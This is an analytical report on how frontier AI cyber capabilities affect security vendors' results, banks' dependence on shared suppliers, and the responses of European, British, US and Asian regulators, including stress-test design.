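Rapid7's revenue fell by about $3 million (StockStory, *Rapid7 (NASDAQ:RPD) Posts Better-Than-Expected Sales In Q2 CY2026, Stock Soars*, 2026). The company planned to cut about 12% of its staff and spend the savings on research, especially AI products (中财网, *Rapid7 Q2财报EPS超预期 加速核心安全AI转型*, 2026). In August, a new chief executive, Wael Mohamed, set out plans for a leaner company (Insider Monkey, *Rapid7 (RPD) Bets On A Sharper Focus To Reverse Its Slide*). Revenue in the following quarter was $212.4 million (Wilder,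 *Rapid7 (NASDAQ:RPD) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.14 EPS*, 2026), above the company's forecast of about $209 million.

AI is not the obvious cause of Rapid7's decline. Management blamed old products outside its main business and was trying to move their users to newer ones. Tenable, which also sells vulnerability management, grew by 8.6% in the same quarter (StockStory, *Tenable (NASDAQ:TENB) Exceeds Q2 CY2026 Expectations*, 2026). In the next quarter it grew by 9.5% and beat the top of its forecast, which Tenable attributed partly to demand for AI features (Johansen, *Tenable Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026). If AI were making vulnerability management obsolete, Tenable should be suffering too. Rapid7 is also a poor test of CSIS's prediction, because more than 80% of its recurring revenue comes from detecting intruders and managing exposure to attack, and testing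 running software is not its main business.

Faster attacks may be helping companies such as Tenable, because customers need to know at once which of their machines have a serious flaw. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports Rapid7's finding that attackers exploited such flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. But Rapid7's researchers saw AI in only 8% of the incidents they tracked, so customers may be responding more to warnings about AI than to attacks that used it.

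CrowdStrike has the strongest evidence of rising demand. Its recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, reached $6.26 billion at the end of October, up 27%, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). The amount it added in the quarter, net of cancellations, was 58% higher than a year earlier, compared with a 32% increase in the quarter to April. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the November figure to customers moving more of their security to CrowdStrike under a flexible licence. Some of this growth may therefore have come from competitors.

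Palo Alto's 39% overstates its growth because the company has bought others, including the identity company CyberArk. The year to July 2026 is a better guide, with total revenue up 24%. Network security grew by 17%, the monitoring business Cortex by 25% and the identity business Idira by 21%, according to 金融界's *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026). The Idira figure is calculated as if Palo Alto had owned the acquired operations throughout. Weighting the three by size gives growth of about 19%, which is still healthy. Profits were weaker, with operating profit in the latest quarter of roughly $100 million, or about 3% of revenue, under standard accounting rules, according to AktienCheck's *Palo-Alto-Networks-Aktie* (2026).

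Fortinet's results were mixed. Riley (2026) reports in *Fortinet plunges 26% after-hours and takes Tenable with it* that sales of products, mainly firewalls, rose by 37%, but services grew by only 13%. The company raised its forecast for billings (the amounts it invoices) for the third time in 2026, but cut its forecast for service revenue by about 1%. Firewall sales can jump because many customers replace old machines in the same year, so services are a better sign of lasting demand.

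These results don't show revenue falling across the industry. Over a year, CrowdStrike's quarterly revenue rose by about $350 million, more than a hundred times the fall in Rapid7's quarterly revenue. The results also support an April prediction by The Information, which called CrowdStrike and Palo Alto underappreciated bets on AI security.

But revenue responds slowly when customers sign long contracts. A customer who signed for three years in January 2026 may have no chance to leave until 2029. Palo Alto had $21.0 billion of contracted work still to deliver or bill at the end of October, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). That equals about 17 months of revenue at the rate the company forecasts. Renewal rates would give an earlier warning, but CrowdStrike (2026) gave no figure in its June results, mentioning only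 "continued strong retention".

The companies in most danger are also the hardest to assess from these results, because Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck are privately owned and do not have to publish quarterly accounts. They could be losing customers to bundled AI tools while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto report record sales. Forrester predicted that the security market would not shrink but that money would move within it, partly towards AI companies. The market does not seem to have shrunk so far. Testing whether money has moved to AI companies would require knowing how much Anthropic, OpenAI and Google earn from security, which is hard to measure when a scanner is included in a larger subscription and has no separate price.

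### AI developers as suppliers and competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI supply models to security companies but also sell tools that compete with some of those companies' products. CrowdStrike uses OpenAI's technology in a product for building security agents, and it leads QuiltWorks, a coalition to repair flaws that AI finds, which includes both Anthropic and OpenAI. In these partnerships, the AI developer supplies a model that can analyse attacks, and the security company supplies data, installed software and customers.

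The security company risks teaching its supplier the business. If a monitoring company sends thousands of alerts a day to Anthropic's model, Anthropic can at least see how much of the service the model performs and what the company pays for it, even if the contract forbids training on the alerts. Anthropic could then raise its prices or sell monitoring itself. Palo Alto's agreement to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion in shares may be partly meant to guard against this. Applied Compute helps customers adapt and run open-weight models, which no AI developer can withdraw.

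Large technology companies have competed with their security partners before. Microsoft bundled its Defender device protection into licences that many businesses already had, and Forrester expects AI developers to copy that strategy. CrowdStrike still grew by 28% in its latest quarter, and it now sells a service in which its specialists look for intruders on computers protected by Defender. Bundling does not necessarily destroy a specialist whose customers think its product is better. Code scanning may be easier to displace because the buyer does not have to install anything on thousands of machines.

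Selective access to models could also favour large security companies. CrowdStrike says it was the only security company among the launch partners of both Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's access programme for defenders. A company with early access can look for flaws in its own products, learn what attacks using the new model look like and advertise that it is prepared. A start-up without access has to wait, even if it has a better idea for using the model.

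It is hard to tell how much this advantage has been worth. CrowdStrike's new subscriptions accelerated after April, but the company was already large and growing, which is probably one reason the developers chose it. Fortinet's billings rose by 29% even though it was not a Glasswing launch partner. Access has also widened since the spring, so the advantage would last only if the same few companies got each new model first.

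### Could trouble among security companies weaken banks?

A bank could lose protection if a security supplier closed, dropped a product or cut too many support staff. The idea that AI could cause this is speculative, because it is based on how banks use security products rather than on a known case of a bank being harmed this way.

If a company that makes device security software closed, its software might keep running for a while, but it would no longer receive information about new attacks. Products that depend on the company's servers could stop at once. The closest precedent, which was unrelated to AI, came in June 2024, when the US government banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its security software in the United States and gave it about 100 days before updates had to stop. Kaspersky then replaced its program on many home computers with another company's, which surprised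 some owners.

A bank would find such a change harder. Suppose it has 20,000 computers and can safely move 500 a day to a new product, so the full move takes 40 working days. If the old supplier gives a month's notice, or about 21 working days, 9,500 computers will still be on the old product when support ends. The bank could move faster by testing less, but that would risk crashes like those in the CrowdStrike outage.

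An established company is unlikely to close suddenly, because its subscriptions are valuable to a buyer, who would normally want to keep the service running. Even Rapid7, with falling sales, had 11,500 customers and $824 million of recurring revenue in August. Gradual decline is a more realistic danger. A struggling supplier may answer calls more slowly, release fewer updates and retire old products, and each retirement forces some customers to switch.

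Acquisitions also leave banks relying on fewer companies. CrowdStrike's $43.9 billion purchase of Zscaler would combine software that monitors devices with software that controls what they can connect to (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*). The combined company would start with more than $10 billion of recurring revenue (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal*). CrowdStrike plans to sell both sets of products under one contract, including to about 8,000 Zscaler customers that do not yet buy from it. An executive told Otto that CrowdStrike wants to be "the operating system of security", though not its customers' only supplier.

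Combining CrowdStrike's and Zscaler's products could make attacks on a bank easier to detect, because staff could see in one place what happened on a laptop and where it connected. Today, an intruder who defeats CrowdStrike's software on a laptop may still face Zscaler's separate checks before reaching the payment system. The bank could lose that backup if the two products came to share an administrator login, because one stolen password might switch off both. This depends on how CrowdStrike joins the products. The companies expect to complete the deal between August 2027 and January 2028, if regulators approve it.

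Banks that choose different security suppliers may still depend on the same AI developer. If ten suppliers use one developer's model to sort alerts, an outage at that developer could slow the detection of intruders at all their customers. A ban like the US export order of June 2026 could have the same effect. A bank can reduce this risk by asking each supplier which model it uses and whether its analysts could sort alerts without it.

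## What are authorities doing, and would it prevent a crisis?

Authorities are mostly telling banks to do familiar security work faster: find flaws, install patches and practise recovering from attacks. This should prevent many ordinary break-ins and shorten others. It would do less to prevent a crisis that began with a flaw in a product many banks use, because banks cannot repair their suppliers' products and few of the new measures bind suppliers.

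### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies took some of the earliest steps by giving defenders special access to their models. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber. Under this programme, models refuse fewer requests for help with legitimate work from security professionals who verify their identity. On 7 May OpenAI extended the programme to GPT-5.5 and offered a variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders of critical infrastructure. According to Crisanto and colleagues, OpenAI trained the variant mainly to be more permissive with security tasks, not to be much more capable.

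Anthropic was more selective in Project Glasswing and chose each participant itself. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Organisations with access at that point included the New York Stock Exchange, SWIFT and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

A head start lasts until attackers have a comparable model. If open models match Mythos Preview four to seven months after its announcement, the April partners had that long to search their code, while an organisation that joined in June had about two to five months. A bank without access had no head start. It still received patches for flaws others found in shared software, but nobody was likely to search the programs it had written itself. It also had more patches to install before attackers could use them to find the flaws they fixed.

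Many European banks were in this position. The ESRB writes that neither company initially gave EU institutions access, and that the later expansion did not reach every member state. In July, euro area banks still could not use some restricted versions, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026).

### The export restriction of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to selected defenders. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to both. Officials were concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. The government lifted the restriction on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass.

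Accounts differ on who lost access. Crisanto and colleagues mention foreign users, while the ESRB writes that Anthropic had to suspend access for all customers to comply. The ESRB's version fits better with the US commerce secretary's later decision to allow 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5, since they would hardly have needed permission if they had never lost access.

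A 19-day interruption is a nuisance for a bank that scans its code every few months, but a bank that relies on the model to sort security alerts could miss an intruder. Australia's banking regulator uses the term "sovereign access" risk for the possibility that a foreign government's decision could disable something a bank depends on. The ESRB fears that governments could use access to exert pressure. Of the leading AI providers that EU financial firms use, only France's Mistral has its headquarters in the EU.

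Wider access would help the excluded banks, but it would also make more banks dependent on the same few American companies. A bank can limit this dependence by keeping an open-weight model in reserve, since no government can switch off a copy the bank already holds. The reserve model would be weaker, but it could keep basic monitoring going. The European Commission plans to be able to evaluate models' cybersecurity skills itself in 2027. That should help European officials judge the danger from a new model, though it would not guarantee that European banks could use the model.

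### The European warning and the October deadline

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), which its board adopted on 25 June and published on 7 July, is not binding. The ESRB expects the defensive benefits of AI to arrive gradually over the next few years, leaving banks at higher risk in the meantime. It calls for timely access to new models across the EU and emphasises protecting payment and settlement systems. It is also concerned that a poorly equipped institution could endanger others. In a press release about the warning, the ESRB called on the EU to build up its own expertise and depend less on foreign AI providers.

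The European Central Bank (ECB) made a firmer demand on the day the warning came out, asking each bank it supervises directly for an action plan by 31 October. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, made the request in a letter to the heads of the banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). The request also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026).

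Each plan had to set out specific measures, with a timetable, a budget and named responsibilities. Buch wanted banks to start with internet-facing systems, speed up patching, improve monitoring and check whether their suppliers were ready for faster patching. For the longer term, she asked them to replace unsupported systems and improve their ability to recover. She also advised them to divide their networks because they should assume that intruders would get past the outer defences. Banks remain fully accountable for risks from services they outsource.

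The ECB also postponed its annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. This was a sensible concession, because the specialists who answer supervisors' questions are often the same people who fix the systems.

In August the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities warned that a disruption lasting several days, or hitting several institutions at once, could spread to the wider economy, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). They were working with national supervisors to clarify what existing rules required, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The EU authorities did not propose a new set of rules.

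It is too early to judge the action plans. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), dated 9 November, shows that supervisors were still assessing them and planned to share good practices with the industry. The ECB's latest annual review of banks, later that month, gives some idea of the starting point. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three quarters received poor scores. A deficiency can be minor, so the 92% does not mean that nearly every bank is easy to break into. The poor scores are more worrying, because the EU's digital resilience law, DORA, had applied since January 2025.

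### The Financial Stability Board's letter

In a letter to G20 ministers, which the FSB (2026) published on 31 August, Andrew Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. He asked governments to support the safe release of new models, and financial firms to ensure they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. Many countries still have no safeguards for how companies develop and release advanced models, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

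Bailey also told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He stressed being able to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines without even a working operating system. The Record compares this scenario with the worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and people might withdraw their money because they no longer trusted their account balances.

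The FSB cannot compel banks to follow its advice. In November it published 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). When it released the draft in June, it said the practices were not an international standard and were not designed for the risks of frontier models (FinTech Global, 2026, *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector*). Only two of the 12 dealt with cyber and supplier risks. FSB members met again on 16 and 17 November and made AI a priority for 2027, and their concerns about AI also included the debt that companies are taking on to invest in it (日本時事新聞, 2026, *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念*).

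### Britain, the United States and Asia

The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued joint advice to British firms on 15 May. Their advice was similar to the ECB's later letter, but they did not ask every bank for a plan. In June an industry group co-chaired by a Bank of England official added voluntary guidance. The group expects that firms will have to fix flaws in days, and sometimes hours, rather than weeks. The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed several firms and found that the discovery of flaws was accelerating faster than the firms' ability to respond. In July Bailey called for international coordination on testing models before release and on recovering from attacks.

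In the United States, a 2026 executive order set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates efforts to find, check and patch flaws across critical infrastructure. The order also gives eligible operators, including banks, more access to the government's security tools. AI developers do not need a licence or advance approval to release a model.

A clearing house could relieve the overloaded people who maintain open-source software. Suppose 30 banks use the same library, their AI models all find the same flaw, and each bank's report takes two hours to read. The volunteer who maintains the library would spend two hours reading instead of 60 if the clearing house checked the flaw and sent a single report. But somebody would still have to write the patch, and a central list of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target for spies. Foreign banks would benefit from the finished patches but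 might not hear about the flaws any earlier.

Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore have set up groups in which banks and officials share information about AI threats. Australia's banking regulator has encouraged organisations with early access to a model to tell their peers what they learn. This takes few resources and can help banks left out of the access programmes, though companies may hesitate to describe flaws in their own systems. Germany's regulator has created a division for targeted IT inspections that take far less time than a full review.

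### What each measure could change

An attack has to pass through several links before it becomes a crisis, and most measures act on only one or two of them.

| Measure | What it mainly improves | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Fewer flaws | Some banks have no access, and access can end suddenly |
| Gold Eagle clearing house | Fewer flaws, faster patching | Maintainers still have to write patches |
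| ECB action plans | Faster patching, faster recovery | A bank has to wait for its supplier's patch |
| Information-sharing groups | Faster patching, less spread between firms | Somebody has to notice the attack first |
| EU and UK oversight of critical suppliers | Less spread between firms | Covers 23 companies and little open-source software |
| FSB letter | Faster recovery | Not binding |

Authorities pay the least attention to how problems spread between firms. Dividing a bank's network keeps an intruder away from its payment system, but it does not help if the company that runs that system fails. Buch asked banks to check that their suppliers could patch quickly, but a medium-sized bank has little power over Microsoft or Amazon. It can threaten to leave a smaller supplier, but only if it can find another and afford to switch.

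Faster recovery is probably the most useful of the four improvements for preventing a crisis. It helps whether an attacker used AI, a stolen password or an unknown flaw, and it limits how long other banks wait for payments. Recovery is also the slowest to improve, because a bank must buy spare equipment, keep copies of its data where intruders cannot reach them, and practise rebuilding its systems.

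### Are the existing rules enough?

Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, conclude that banks and supervisors already have most of the rules they need and should implement them faster. Both the attack methods and the defences are mostly familiar. Under existing international standards, banks should manage patches, map what their critical services depend on, test their recovery plans and control the risks from suppliers. The paper accepts that some gaps remain and suggests additions for banks that use AI agents, such as activity logs, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop an agent.

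The ESRB is more pessimistic, warning that there is "no fully effective mitigation framework" if many institutions are hit at once. In its view, an adequate response would have to include AI developers, software companies, security firms and open-source maintainers as well as banks and their supervisors.

The ESRB and the institute agree more than their conclusions suggest. The ESRB describes DORA as a comprehensive framework for managing a financial institution's own technology risks, and the institute wants authorities to look beyond banks to their suppliers. They differ mainly on whether good practice at each bank, together with existing supplier rules, would be enough if a product used by many banks failed.

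If attackers have a working exploit for a flaw in a supplier's software on day 2, the supplier publishes a patch on day 14, and a bank installs it 10 days later, the bank is exposed for 22 days. The table shows how this exposure changes when either side works faster.

| Change | Days exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Bank installs the patch in 5 days instead of 10 | 17 |
| Bank installs the patch at once | 12 |
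| Supplier takes 7 days instead of 14 | 15 |
| Supplier takes 7 days and bank installs in 5 | 10 |

Even a bank that does its part perfectly is exposed for 12 days, so faster work by banks cannot solve the whole problem. A bank could switch off the affected feature or use a backup, and existing rules encourage it to plan for this. But if most banks use the same flawed payment software and all switch it off, payments could stop.

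Some existing rules do apply to suppliers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to handle flaws throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027 and largely exempts volunteers who write open-source software without selling it. European supervisors can inspect the suppliers they have designated as critical and make recommendations to them. Supervisors can use these powers to improve a supplier's defences over months, but not to get a patch within two days.

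The ECB's review partly supports both sides. If most banks have weaknesses under the current rules, following those rules better would remove a lot of risk, as the institute argues. But banks that have struggled to meet the current standard will not easily meet it at several times the speed. The ESRB adds that a bank facing too many urgent patches has to choose between leaving some flaws open and testing patches less, however diligent it is.

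The institute's view is therefore more convincing for attacks on single banks, while the ESRB's is more convincing for a flaw that many banks share. However, "fully effective" is a very demanding standard. Bank capital rules do not meet it either, since banks still fail, but they make failures rarer and less damaging. The EU already has a framework for financial authorities to share information during a major cyber incident, but the ESRB's own remedy is also incomplete because coordination does not give authorities engineers who can repair a supplier's product.

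### What stress tests and exercises have covered

Most tests so far have examined banks one at a time or have relied on discussion. In the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, 109 banks had to explain how they would respond to an attack that damaged the databases of their core systems, but only 28 of them had to carry out an actual recovery test. Penetration tests on live systems show whether one bank can detect an intruder, but reveal little about what would happen if its competitors were also under attack.

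The Bank of England looked more closely at the wider system in its 2024 test. Participants supplied data and attended workshops about how they would respond, and together they examined the effects on operations, finances and public confidence. Workshops are a good way to find out whether firms expect different things from each other, but they cannot show whether a backup will start.

Quantum Dawn VIII, an industry exercise organised by the American securities association SIFMA, had more than 1,000 participants and lasted three days, according to Protiviti's *SIFMA’s Quantum Dawn VIII After-Action Report*. The scenario combined several crises, including a category 5 hurricane. Such an exercise mainly tests how people communicate and make decisions with incomplete information.

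In her July letter, Buch suggested that banks practise for fast, large-scale attacks, widespread break-ins through unknown flaws, destroyed data and the loss of a cloud service. Hong Kong is developing a framework for testing how banks respond and recover. Buch's scenarios are the right ones, but a bank that practises alone may count on help that would not be available in a real crisis.

Testing banks separately would not show whether a shared supplier could help them all at once. Suppose 40 banks use the same supplier, which has 100 engineers who can rebuild a bank's systems, and each bank needs 20 engineers for three days. Tested separately, every bank recovers in three days and passes. If all 40 fail together, the engineers can help only five banks at a time, so the last banks take 24 days to recover.

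Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam (2025) simulated simultaneous failure for the IMF with Finnish data. They found that banks' end-of-day cash shortages were worst when an attack hit a major bank, or several banks through a shared provider. An attack on the central payment system itself caused less trouble, because the system could queue payments and reduce the cash needed to settle them. This suggests that a test should include the failure of a shared provider. They warn that a longer or more severe disruption could have worse effects.

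A realistic test of simultaneous failure would need several things that bank-by-bank tests lack:

- **A map of shared technology.** Organisers would have to know which banks use a product and for which services, including products hidden inside other suppliers' software.
- **The suppliers themselves.** Cloud, security and AI companies would have to show how many customers they could help at once.
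- **Several days of payments.** A shortage of cash that banks can handle on Monday may be unmanageable by Wednesday, so organisers would need to calculate each day's payments from the results of the day before, with and without central bank loans.
- **Damaged data.** Some banks should have to rebuild their records from backups on empty machines, while the others decide whether to keep paying them.
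- **A result for the whole system.** The organisers should measure how many wages, bills and large payments still go through. Ninety banks out of 100 could pass while the ten that carry most payments fail.

Organisers could run such a test without switching off 40 real banks. They could combine a simulation of payments with recovery tests on spare equipment, and have the suppliers' staff work on all the banks' requests during the same week. The October alert about PHP came closer to simultaneous disruption than most planned exercises, because many banks had to act within hours. But settlement between banks continued, so the alert did not test how banks would cope without it.
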